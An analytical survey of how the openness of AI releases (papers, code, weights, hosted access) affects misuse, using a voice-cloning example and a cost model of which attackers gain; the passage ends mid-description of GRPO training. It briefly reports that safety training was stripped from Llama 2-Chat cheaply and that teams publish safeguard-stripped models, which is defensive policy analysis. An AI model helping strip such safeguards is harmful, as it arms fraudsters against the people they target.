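# Levels of openness in AI releases and how each affects misuse

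## What can be released and how openness is graded

A modern AI system has several components that a developer can publish or withhold separately: the method, which the developer may describe in a paper, the programs that carry it out, the examples the system learned from, and a large file of numbers that holds what it learned. A developer can also withhold every component and let people use the system over the internet while it stays on machines that the developer or a partner controls. This is called hosted access. The release level is the set of components, or the kind of access, that outsiders receive.

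Developers, researchers and governments argue about release levels because the same material can be used for both research and misuse. A file that lets a university check a company's results may also let a fraudster run the company's system without monitoring.

Misuse means deliberate harmful use. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) counts as malicious all practices intended as an attack on the security of individuals, groups or a society. It leaves out accidents, biased results and the wider effects of AI on jobs, and admits that its definition is loose because people disagree about what is malicious. *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) also separates intended from unintended harm and calls the intended kind "mal-use".

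### The components of a voice-cloning system

Both works use voice cloning as an example. A voice-cloning system takes a recording of a person and a typed sentence, and produces audio in which that person seems to speak the sentence. Translators and audio editors want such a tool, and so do scammers who phone elderly people pretending to be a grandchild in trouble. Suppose a lab has built one and must decide what to release.

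The least a developer can publish is the claim that its system works, perhaps with a few sample clips. This doesn't let anyone else run the system, but it shows competitors and criminals that the goal can be achieved. A paper also describes the architecture, meaning the arrangement of calculations that turns the input into sound, and reports how well the system performed. Papers vary greatly in detail. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a scheme for classifying releases, distinguishes a technical report, which explains what a model does but not necessarily how to reproduce it, from a research paper, which covers the methods in full. A developer can also publish pseudocode, an outline of the program in steps that people can follow but computers can't run. A competent programmer can turn it into a working program with some guessing.

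Training settings, or hyperparameters, are choices made before training starts, such as how many recordings the computer processes at once and how much it adjusts the model after each mistake. A wrong choice can ruin an expensive training run. Brundage and colleagues noticed that many groups published their source code without these settings, which leaves outsiders able to run the code but with a model that performs poorly.

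Source code comes in two main kinds, training code and inference code. Training code builds the model. Marda (2024) explains in *Technical Readout*, a summary of an expert meeting on openness, that it defines the training cycles and the formula that scores the model's errors. Other programs clean the data beforehand, which for a voice cloner would mean cutting up recordings and matching them to transcripts. Inference code runs the finished model. In a voice cloner, it takes in a typed sentence and a voice sample and outputs the audio.

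The weights are the numbers that the model learns in training. They start close to random, and the training code adjusts them repeatedly until the synthetic speech resembles the real recordings. By the end, they contain everything the system has learned about human voices. The weights are a file that cannot run by itself, but with the architecture and the inference code they are enough to run the system. The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source software licences, defines an AI model as exactly these three components. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the rest is public.

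Two kinds of data shape a model's weights. Pretraining data makes up most of it and gives the model its general ability. For a speech model, this is many hours of recordings from many speakers. Fine-tuning data is a smaller dataset used to train an existing model further and change what it does. The laboratory might fine-tune on telephone recordings so that the output sounds natural on a phone line. Someone else who has the weights might fine-tune on a few hours of one politician's speeches so that the model imitates that politician's voice.

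The last kind of release is a packaged application, with a button for uploading a voice sample and a box for the text, that people can use without knowing any machine learning. The application may also include a safeguard against harmful use. Ovadya and Whittlestone give the example of Lyrebird, a voice-cloning company that made users record particular phrases and would not train on other recordings, which made it harder to clone someone's voice without their consent. A company can keep such a check in place on its own servers, but a user who can edit code can delete it from a downloaded copy of the program.

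| Component | To run the system | To modify it | To rebuild it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that it works | No use | No use | Shows that the attempt can succeed |
| Paper | Little use | Helpful | Helpful, depending on detail |
| Pseudocode | No use | Helpful | Helpful |
| Training settings | No use | Helpful | Necessary, or found by costly trial |
| Training code | No use | Helpful; general-purpose tools may do | Necessary, or written afresh |
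| Inference code | Necessary | Necessary for using the result | Necessary for using the result |
| Weights | Necessary | Necessary | Not necessary; training produces new ones |
| Pretraining data | No use | No use | Necessary, or a substitute |
| Fine-tuning data | No use | Necessary, but people can bring their own | Necessary for the same behaviour |
| Packaged application | Sufficient | Only as far as its menus allow | No use |

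An outsider has to supply whatever the laboratory withholds. The money, skill, computing power and data this takes are called the reproduction cost. A partial release, which publishes some components and withholds others, raises the reproduction cost by an amount that depends on which components are withheld. If the voice cloner's weights are public, withholding its pretraining data makes it much harder to rebuild but no harder to run.

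### From a curve to a ladder

An appendix to the 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues plots a curve of openness against the skill an outsider needs to reproduce a capability. Openness ranges from a vague description of an achievement, through pseudocode, to source code with trained models and tutorials. The less a developer shares, the more skill and computing power others need, which lowers the risk of malicious use but also slows research and hinders legitimate users. Their example of a capability that might be too risky to publish in full was voice synthesis for a chosen speaker, because it could be used for disinformation and automated spear phishing (fraudulent messages written for a particular victim). They also saw an argument for publishing it, since people who test defences by attacking them would want the same tool.

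The curve is a sketch, not based on measurements. Brundage and colleagues listed it as an open question whether anyone could say something both detailed and general about the skill required to get from, for example, pseudocode to a working system. They also suspected that openness might have more than one axis, and hosted access gives a good reason to think so. Someone can use a voice-cloning website with almost no skill and learn almost nothing about how to reproduce its capability. The curve tracks the skill needed to reproduce a capability, but plenty of misuse requires only the skill needed to use it. The 2018 report discusses hosted systems separately, under the name "central access licensing", and never places them on the curve.

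A year later, Ovadya and Whittlestone divided the release decision into what to release, when to release it, and to whom. Their options for content range from a complete system that anyone can operate, through modifiable systems, source code, training data and trained models, down to a paper. They also include ideas for harmful uses, which a researcher may or may not publish. Each item varies in degree, since a paper can be more or less detailed and a model more or less powerful.

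A developer can publish immediately, on a fixed later date, after reviews at set intervals, or when some outside event occurs, such as another group replicating the work. It can also publish successively stronger versions, which is called staged release. It can release the material to the public, to applicants it approves one by one, to people and organisations that have passed an audit, or to informal circles of research groups that trust each other. The laboratory with the voice cloner could therefore give the weights to telephone companies in March, so that they can build detectors, and release the paper to everybody in September. That plan can't be placed on a single scale of openness. Ovadya and Whittlestone listed these options without recommending any of them, and they had no data on how much misuse each one prevents.

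The line came back in 2023, in a more detailed form. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022 along six levels:

- fully closed, where nobody outside the developer can use the system or see its components;
- gradual or staged release;
- hosted access through a simple interface such as a chat page;
- access through an API, a programming interface by which other software sends requests to the model, sometimes with extra functions such as fine-tuning;
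- downloadable, where people can obtain the model but some components, such as the training data, stay private;
- fully open, with every component available.

Solaiman also grouped components by use. Some give access to the model itself, some help outsiders analyse its risks (evaluation results, information about the data), and some help them replicate it (training code, configuration settings, a technical paper). The groups overlap, because replicating a model exactly also requires its original training data, which Solaiman lists under risk analysis.

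Staged release differs from the other levels on the gradient because it describes the timing of a release, and a staged system eventually ends up at another level. The gradient lists GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI released in steps during 2019, as staged, although Solaiman notes that by 2023 it might count as downloadable. Gating, which means vetting people before giving them access, is not a separate level and can apply to hosted, API and downloadable systems.

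*How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, reworks the gradient into seven levels. It drops staged release and adds publication of a paper. The levels are fully closed (0); publication of a paper (1); query access through an API (2); "modular" API access, which shows selected users more of the model's workings (3); gated download (4); ungated download (5); and fully open (6). Brammer rates each level for several risks. The rating for malicious use is low at levels 0 and 1, low-medium at 2, medium at 3, medium-high at 4 and 5, and high at 6.

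These ratings are expert opinion. Brammer drew on interviews, a survey and a working group, and stated that the group's collective judgment filled gaps in the literature. The evidence for the top step, from medium-high to high, is especially weak. Brammer cites researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 13B for less than $200. They needed the weights but nothing that Meta had kept private, and *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) lists Llama 2 among the models whose training data stayed secret. The example therefore supports a high rating for downloadable weights alone equally well. Brammer offers no separate evidence on whether also publishing the training data and training code adds to the danger.

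### Definitions that turn on licences

Marda sorts schemes for grading openness into gradients, scores (a system earns, say, seven points out of nine) and binary tests, in which a system either qualifies as open or does not. *The Model Openness Framework* combines a binary test with a set of classes. It uses "openness" only for licences, the legal terms on which people may use a component, and "completeness" for how many of 17 components a developer provides. Class III, the lowest, requires the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation. Class II adds training and inference code and materials for evaluation. Class I adds the datasets, the full research paper and snapshots of the weights from earlier in training. Every required component must carry an acceptable licence, except datasets, which may carry any licence. A developer who forbids even a few uses of the weights gets no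 class.

Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition is a binary test. People must be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. To make that possible, the developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The last requirement does not cover the data itself, and *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* records that people still contest it. The Open Source Initiative's explanatory statement, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, describes the expected package as including all the training data that the developer can legally share. Statutes have their own definitions of open source, with different consequences.

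Grading licences is useful for judging whether a business may build on a model. Licences matter little for misuse, because someone who plans to clone a stranger's voice for fraud will not be deterred by the terms of use. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) makes this point about open-weight models in general, arguing that enforcement is weak and that the technical availability of the weights is therefore the more pressing concern. The framework's three classes differ little in this respect, since even the lowest includes the weights and the architecture.

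### Where the scales disagree

The vocabulary of openness has kept growing, and the same system is classified differently under different schemes. According to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), Paris and colleagues found 98 distinct concepts of openness across different fields. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) calls a model "closed" if people can reach it only through an interface with hidden workings. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) ranks sharing options, and the top two differ in whether they restrict use. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) uses the common division between open weights and open source.

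| System | One grading | A conflicting grading | Cause of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, a language model from DeepMind | Fully closed (Solaiman; level 0 for Brammer) | Level 1 by Brammer's own definition, since DeepMind published a long paper on it | Whether a paper counts as a release |
| GPT-2 | Staged release (Solaiman) | An example under modular API access, level 3 (Brammer) | Timing mixed with type of access |
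| ChatGPT and similar chat services | Hosted access, third of six levels (Solaiman) | Closed (*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*) | Whether "closed" refers to use or to components |
| Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral | Fully open, level 6 (Brammer) | Open weights only (*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*) | Whether secret training data matters |
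| gpt-oss, from OpenAI | Open weights (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*) | Partially open, a separate category from open weights (*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*) | Where "partial" begins |
| BLOOM, from the research collective BigScience | Fully open (Solaiman; Brammer) | "Source-available", hence not open (*The Model Openness Framework*); one place below fully open (*International AI Safety Report 2026*) | Whether limits on use in the licence matter |

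Some of these conflicts are only about words, and a committee could settle them, but the conflict over Gopher is more fundamental. The voice-cloning example has ten components, and if each is either published or withheld, there are 1,024 possible releases. One release is plainly more open than another when it contains everything in the other plus something more, but most pairs can't be ranked this way. Suppose one laboratory publishes its paper, training code and all its recordings but withholds the weights, while a second publishes weights and inference code but doesn't explain how it made them. Neither package contains the other, so anyone who ranks them on a ladder is implicitly deciding which components count for more. The second package is far more useful to a gang with no engineers, while a well-funded group that wants to build a better cloner may prefer the first. Such differences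 between attackers recur throughout the subject.

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, which give an attacker a working system but little insight into how to make one. Its model card (a standard document describing a model) discloses little about the training data beyond its size in trillions of tokens, or word fragments, and its emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* reports. This has become the usual pattern. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models with disclosed and available training data accounted for 79% of model downloads in 2022 and just under 40% in 2025. Gopher is the opposite case. Outsiders could read about it at length but could not access it, so an attacker could gain insight from the paper into how to make such a model but would not get a working one.

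Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Unbundling AI Openness*, conclude that the single spectrum is left over from ordinary software, where access to source code settled nearly everything. They propose replacing it with a matrix that grades openness separately for data, model artifacts such as weights, source code, documentation, metadata (the logs and records of how a system behaves in use) and infrastructure. The matrix is harder to use because it gives no overall rank, and a regulator who wants a threshold still has to choose one component and draw the line there. But it makes that choice visible, which helps in assessing misuse because a reader can tell nearly all of what an attacker has received from "weights and inference code, no training data" and very little from "open".

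### Availability and practical access

Even a complete list of published components does not show whether people can use them. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish availability (whether a component has been released) from access (whether people can use it in practice). They divide access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (skill, interfaces and tools) and utility (whether the system does what its user needs, for instance in the right language). For example, published code that depends on a company's internal libraries is available, but outsiders largely cannot run it.

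Nobel and colleagues illustrate resourcing with Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta with 405 billion weights. Stored at one byte each, the weights take up 405 gigabytes of memory. The Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI, holds 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000 when they wrote. They estimate that running the model takes at least eight H100s, which would cost $200,000, excluding servers. At the original precision of two bytes per weight, the model needs 810 gigabytes and eleven processors. Working memory for the longest inputs adds another 123 gigabytes, which raises the total to twelve processors and $300,000. Retraining all the weights takes 3.25 terabytes, or about forty processors, though some fine-tuning methods need less memory because they adjust only a small part of the model. Anyone could download the model, but few could run it on their own equipment, so Nobel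 and colleagues describe hardware as a bottleneck that no software licence can remove.

These figures are rough and date from early 2025, and they overstate the obstacle for an attacker in a hurry. Instead of buying processors, the attacker can rent them by the hour or pay a company that hosts open-weight models and charges by the amount of text. Solaiman and colleagues put the base hardware for DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, at $256,000, while the developer charged $1.10 per million tokens of output through its own API. Small models that imitate DeepSeek's larger reasoning model, R1, could run on a personal computer. A voice cloner may well be small enough to avoid all these difficulties.

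Solaiman and colleagues compared these two models with two whose weights were private, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four had a chat interface, an API and some way to fine-tune. A person with a web browser and no machine-learning skill could do nearly the same things with the open-weight models as with the closed ones, but others had more control over how the closed models were used. The operator of a hosted model can check who is calling, limit the rate of requests and cut off an account, while nobody else can see what a user does with a private copy.

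The skill needed to use a model and the model's usefulness vary independently of its cost. An open-weight model with no interface can only be used by someone who can set up the software, and free tools that simplify the setup are equally available to students and criminals. The documentation for Llama 3.1 named eight languages and that for DeepSeek v3 named dozens. Each additional language makes a model useful to more people, and also to anyone who wants to deceive them. Solaiman and colleagues list a benefit and a risk for almost every variable of this sort but do not weigh them against each other, so their framework cannot be used to judge whether a given release is wise.

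The paper describes release as the initial conditions, because access keeps changing after the developer decides what to release. A laboratory might publish the weights of a voice cloner without an interface, relying on the difficulty of using them as a safeguard, but it cannot stop a stranger from adding an interface the following week.

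## Which attackers gain from each level

Each component of a release helps some attackers a great deal and others hardly at all. For example, an interface that a third party adds to a published voice-cloning model helps people who could not run the bare weights, but not a programmer who could have built one in a weekend.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) provides a way to assess whether publishing a piece of research does more to help people who want to misuse it or people who want to stop them. This assessment leaves out the scientific and economic benefits of openness, so it is only one input to a decision about release.

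### The Goldilocks zone

How much a publication helps an attacker depends partly on whether the attacker would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by doing the research or by getting it from other attackers (counterfactual possession). It also depends on the attacker's ability to find the publication, understand it, fill in whatever it leaves out and apply it. Defensive research can help attackers too, since a forger can study a detector's design to learn what to avoid.

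More capable attackers can apply a publication more easily, but they are also more likely to have managed without it. A paper on voice cloning is of little use to a gang with no programmers, which can't apply it, or to an intelligence agency with its own speech researchers, which would have developed the technique anyway. Attackers between these extremes gain the most because they can apply the result but couldn't have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of capability the "Goldilocks zone".

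Which attackers gain from a publication depends on the kind of knowledge it contains. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have found a result, no attacker would have discovered it independently, so even the most capable attackers gain. If the publication includes a program that anyone can run, the attackers who gain include "script kiddies", people who attack computers with tools that others wrote.

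An AI publication often contains several kinds of knowledge, each most useful to a different range of attackers. A strong scientific insight matters most to highly capable groups that had not quite reached it themselves. Code matters more to weaker groups, because strong ones can reconstruct it from the paper. Weights matter most to groups that can't afford the training, especially when it takes a lot of computing power. Shevlane and Dafoe drew these ranges as curves without data, so the curves show the order of the ranges but not their width.

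### Hazards and the path to sustained use

Ovadya and Whittlestone make a similar division, sorting research by the type of hazard it creates. A product hazard is software that people can use for harm as it stands. It mainly helps attackers who have little technical skill or only a weak motive, such as hacking for fun. A data hazard is detailed information, including code, training data and trained models. It helps attackers who have some technical ability but lack good researchers. An attention hazard draws attention to an idea, for example that voice cloning would improve phone scams. It helps attackers who had not realised that a new technology could be useful to them.

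A packaged voice-cloning application is a product hazard, its weights and code are data hazards, and even the claim that it works can be an attention hazard. Remedies for these hazards can conflict. A laboratory that keeps quiet about scams gives scammers fewer ideas, but telephone companies may not pay to make caller numbers harder to fake until the public is worried.

An attacker who is able to use a capability may still not use it. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a path from awareness to deployment to sustained use. A scammer has to hear about voice cloning, believe it works and perhaps persuade a boss that it is worth paying for. Deployment depends on whether the gang can hire someone with the right skills, reproduce the system, remove its restrictions and fit it into existing work. A gang that already has callers and scripts can add a cloned voice without changing how it operates. Use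 continues only if the gang believes the new method pays, and some gangs have no good way to tell whether it does.

By 2019, Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expressions in a video, had been public for three years, but no one had turned it into an easy-to-use product. Ovadya and Whittlestone thought the lack of such a product made harmful use vastly less likely. Researchers could make synthetic photographs of faces for well over a year before websites began to offer them to anyone. People who create fake accounts could then immediately use them instead of stolen photographs, which a reverse image search can expose.

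Once a technology is easy to use and attackers have found it worth using, it is much harder to contain. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the access ratchet, because access generally widens and doesn't narrow again. The ratchet also weakens the argument that a capability must be harmless because nobody has misused it, since the capability could be at any stage of becoming accessible to attackers.

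*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) similarly separates evidence about whether a system can serve a given malicious use at all, how well it does so compared with other methods, and whether people actually use it that way. A positive finding on one question doesn't settle the next. Actual use is also hard to measure because attackers hide what they do.

### A cost model

The Goldilocks zone is easier to work with if money stands in for capability. Let R_0 be the cost of the cheapest route to a capability without the release, and let R_L be the reproduction cost once a developer has released at level L. The release adds the attackers whose budgets cover R_L but not R_0. If N(c) is the number of attackers who can spend at least c, then:

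gain from level L = N(R_L) − N(R_0), or zero if R_L is not below R_0.

The numbers in this example are invented. Building a system from scratch costs $20 million, which is R_0. A published paper cuts the cost to $5 million, code to $1 million, weights to $10,000, and a packaged tool to $100. Of 1,000 attackers, 2 have at least $20 million, 8 have between $5 million and $20 million, 20 have between $1 million and $5 million, 170 have between $10,000 and $1 million, and 800 have between $100 and $10,000.

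| Release | Cost to the attacker | Attackers who can afford it | Gain if R_0 is $20 million | Gain if an equal open-weight model exists (R_0 is $10,000) | Gain if R_0 is $20 million and rebuilding from the paper costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | $5 million ($1 million in the last column) | 10 (30 in the last column) | 8 | 0 | 28 |
| Code | $1 million | 30 | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Weights | $10,000 | 200 | 198 | 0 | 198 |
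| Packaged tool | $100 | 1,000 | 998 | 800 | 998 |

With R_0 at $20 million, each further step helps a different group. Publishing the research paper enables the 8 attackers who have at least $5 million but less than $20 million. Releasing the code enables another 20, the weights another 170 and the tool another 800. The two richest attackers gain nothing at any level because they could have built the system anyway. The other 998 of the 1,000 depend on what the developer publishes. Shevlane and Dafoe say one should look at the whole population of wrongdoers, in reply to people who sometimes cite self-sufficient attackers, usually states, to argue that secrecy is pointless.

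If somebody else has already released an equally capable open-weight model, 200 attackers can use the capability before the developer releases anything. Publishing the paper, code or weights then adds no attackers, but releasing a packaged tool adds the 800 who can't set up a model themselves.

Now suppose there is no such model, but better programming tools let a competent team rebuild the system from the paper for $1 million. The paper then adds 28 attackers, as many as the code does, so withholding the code no longer keeps anyone out. This can happen years after publication, and a developer who chose a partial release because rebuilding was expensive can't control how long it stays expensive.

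### Headcount and harm

The example counts only the people who could obtain a capability. Expected harm also depends on how likely each attacker is to try and how much damage an attempt does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the 800 poorest attackers has a 10% chance of trying and would steal $5,000, for a total expected loss of $400,000. If each of the 8 attackers who need the paper has a 5% chance of trying and would cause $50 million of damage, their total is $20 million. Publishing the paper then adds fifty times as much expected harm as the last step to a packaged tool, though it helps a hundredth as many people. For a voice cloner, the packaged tool might add more harm, because many small frauds can total a large loss and a rich attacker can't do much more with a fake voice than a poor one can.

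In past attacks, budget and damage were only loosely connected. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects the costs of past operations to sort attackers into budget tiers. Of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than $50,000. The September 11 attacks cost about $900,000 in 2026 dollars and killed nearly 3,000 people. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million, also in 2026 dollars, on making the nerve agent sarin, but its attack on the Tokyo subway killed fewer than twenty. These figures fit the assumption that most attackers have small budgets, though they measure what groups spent on an operation, not what they could have spent.

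Money is only one of six attributes in Zhang's scheme, along with AI skill, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, access to equipment, and time. One of Zhang's hypothetical attackers is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone and has less than $1,000, but has access to a university laboratory and several months to work. Another is a criminal group of five with up to $1 million, good AI skills and about a week. The cost model ranks the graduate among the weakest attackers and the group well above. For a biological attack, that order is probably wrong, because the graduate already has the training and equipment that the group would have to buy.

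The model also assumes that attackers never help each other. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) divides attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors, and argues that the interaction between these tiers matters more than any one of them. A professional team can strip an AI model's safeguards and publish the result, which ordinary users then download and run. In the worked example, if just one of the 170 attackers who gained from the weights builds a $100 tool and posts it online, the weights release adds 998 attackers instead of 198.

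This applies less to very large models. Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and at Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes model weights, think the largest open-weight models mainly help well-resourced actors because running and fine-tuning them takes so much computing power and expertise. Z.AI has an interest in that conclusion, but the hardware costs of such models support it, though less so as hardware gets cheaper.

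### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The results of the cost model depend heavily on R_0, and so does much of the debate about open models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that open-weight models should be assessed by their marginal risk, meaning how much they add to the risk of deliberate misuse beyond closed models or existing technology such as web search.

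Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for analysing each kind of misuse. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes existing defences, gives evidence of the risk that open models add, considers how easily new defences could counter it, and lists the uncertainties and assumptions. Six of the seven earlier studies they examined were incomplete by this standard. In a typical case, researchers studying biological weapons had shown that a language model could give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but the same information was on the internet, so the result alone did not establish any added risk.

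Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two cases. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers and defenders had both used such tools for years and defenders have better access to their own systems. They judged the risk to be considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent. Older tools had already done serious harm, including a Telegram bot that had produced over 100,000 images. Open image models made the problem worse because people could fine-tune them on a particular person and run them on a laptop or phone.

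The verdict on software flaws, which assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, has held up poorly. Zhang notes that by April 2026 Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from the public because of cybersecurity concerns. The broader evidence remains thin, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still describes it as unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

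Shevlane and Dafoe rejected part of this approach four years before Kapoor and colleagues published it. When estimating how much a publication helps attackers, they subtract what attackers would discover themselves or share with each other. They don't subtract what other researchers will soon publish, and they reject the argument that a paper adds little to the existing literature. They say a researcher should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?"

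The disagreement matters most when several developers are in the same position. Suppose two laboratories have equally good systems, and each expects the other to publish its weights within months. Each sets R_0 at $10,000, calculates a gain of zero and publishes. Together they give the capability to 198 more attackers, none of whom are counted in either calculation. If both had asked what the whole field should do, they would have compared 198 extra attackers if both publish with none if neither does.

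A field-wide agreement to limit openness may fail because some groups ignore it and gain a competitive edge, which Ovadya and Whittlestone call the defector problem. If two laboratories withhold their weights and a third publishes equivalent ones, the first two have given up the benefits of openness and attackers have the capability anyway. Restraint may still delay attackers, and Ovadya and Whittlestone think that slowing the access ratchet could be worthwhile because defences can improve in the meantime. The length of the delay depends on how closely competitors follow. *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by less than a year.

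A baseline that moves with each release also lets a series of small releases add up to a gain too large to be allowed in one release. In the worked example, suppose a rule forbids any release that adds more than 30 attackers to those who already have the capability. The paper adds 8 and the code adds 20, so both pass. Releasing the full weights would add 170, so the rule forbids it. But the developer, or several competitors in turn, could instead publish six weaker models, each somewhat more useful than the last and each adding 28 or 29 attackers. All six would pass, and 200 attackers would end up with the capability, the same number as if the full weights had been released at once. If the gain were measured from the original $20 million baseline, it would already be 28 after the code, and the first of the six models would fail the test.

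In the forum post *marginal risk is bs*, Krueger, a machine-learning professor, objects that a developer can pass any test of marginal risk by moving at the same pace in smaller steps. He adds that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%. The total is slightly lower, about 9.6% if the risks are independent, because several systems could each cause the same disaster, but the difference hardly matters for small risks.

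The problem is worse for open weights because nobody can withdraw them after release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release only against the previous one. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI compared them with models that were already available. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objected that the baseline for such a comparison keeps changing.

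Companies also use competitors as a baseline when they decide how strong their own safeguards should be. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to this idea, explicitly or implicitly. The companies reason that weaker safeguards add little risk if an equally capable model with weak safeguards is already available. Williams and colleagues argue that, for misuse, this holds only if attackers know about the other model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, since attackers can do more with two models that have different strengths than with either one alone.

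The same conditions apply to R_0. It is $10,000 only for attackers who have heard of the existing open-weight model and can run it. If a famous company releases an equivalent model, it may reach people the obscure one never reached, and the table's zero would then be wrong.

Williams and colleagues also compare the situation to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where any two exposures are enough to cause cancer. Each mine can truthfully claim that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would hold all five liable.

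Part of the dispute arises because people use "marginal risk" for two different measurements. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean. The later baseline is right for predicting what one more release will change, but it can't show whether the total risk has become too high. *International AI Safety Report* (2025) argues that companies or regulators must first set a tolerable level of risk and compare the increments with it. A developer could then report both the attackers added since the last comparable release and those added since a fixed date. Agreeing on the tolerable level is the difficult part, and none of these works solves it.

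### Defenders and the cost of a fix

Publication also reaches people who want to prevent misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe apply the same tests to them, asking whether they would have had the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The benefit also depends on whether publication brings more people to work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and what it costs to put it in place everywhere.

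Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders more than attackers. A programmer can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to millions of computers. Attackers may well have found the flaw already, so keeping it secret protects little. For these reasons, computer-security researchers usually publish flaws after giving the software's maker time to fix them. In 2019, several AI researchers used the same reasoning when debating whether to publish text generators that could write fake news.

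In some fields, publishing knowledge helps attackers more than defenders. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key. The complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks one building at a time. Some viruses have no vaccine, so knowing how to make them helps attackers more than doctors. A design for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone protect people from a nuclear attack.

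Shevlane and Dafoe consider much AI misuse closer to these cases than to software, because AI can imitate people and so exploit ordinary social habits. They cite criminals who used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive by phone. The fraud worked because people recognise each other by voice, a useful habit that no software update can change. Researchers sometimes propose warning the public about fakes, but constant suspicion is tiring and can make people doubt true information too.

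Automatic detection is the usual defense, and publishing a model can help others build a detector for it, but attackers can use the detector too. In tests of Grover, a system that writes fake news articles, filtering its output through a detector left articles that were harder to detect unless the detector trained on many of them. Even a detector that works may be impractical. To catch a cloned voice on the telephone, someone would have to monitor calls, pay for the computing and accept false alarms about real people.

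Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will help misuse more than protection in a significant share of cases, and more often than in computer security. They offer examples but no measurements. Their argument is also weaker where defenders can act without changing the habit that attackers exploit. A bank can require a second check before a large transfer, however convincing the caller's voice. Kapoor and colleagues point out that spam filters stop fraudulent emails whether a person or a machine wrote them, and that websites can remove abusive images even when no one can control the tool that made them.

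The effect of openness also depends on who the defenders are. A large social network has its own AI researchers and would probably have discovered a published method itself, so publication helps it little while helping attackers in the Goldilocks zone. But Tse and colleagues argue that open weights let small defenders inspect a model, adapt it and run it on their own machines without depending on a few companies. In their view, whether this lowers the total risk depends on whether defences spread faster than the models improve and reach attackers.

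When attackers use AI against software, defenders can send out a fix, but they may lose their old advantage. Zhang observes that defenders must guard against every flaw when an attacker needs only one, and that they hesitate to put unreliable AI tools into the systems attackers most want to reach. Early polling of experts suggests that AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term.

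## Papers and other descriptions

A description of an AI system can't be run, however detailed it is, so a reader who wants the capability has to build the system. The description reduces the searching and failed experiments needed to do that.

### What each kind of description saves

News that something works shows readers that it is worth attempting, which can matter most to those already able to act on it. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier's 2022 set of case studies for Rethink Priorities, follows the spread of models like GPT-3, a text generator with 175 billion weights that OpenAI described in May 2020. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and processors to build such a model but, according to the study, lacked the insight that it would be so useful. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI described GPT-3. Cottier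 estimates that without OpenAI's papers, another group would have taken about six months longer to make the discovery, with a range of one to eighteen months. An attacker without a data centre can get the idea from the same news but lacks the means to carry it out.

A results summary gives a model's scores and sometimes shows how performance rises with size. OpenAI's 2024 announcement of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, gave results but did not disclose the training method. Anyone trying to reproduce a model from such a summary still has to find a method. The scores help them check their work, because people who rebuild a system badly often can't tell until they compare their copy with the original.

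A description of the method names the training procedure. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, with a paper on how it had trained it. DeepSeek took a general language model, set it problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for correct ones. The procedure, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each question and gives each answer an "advantage":

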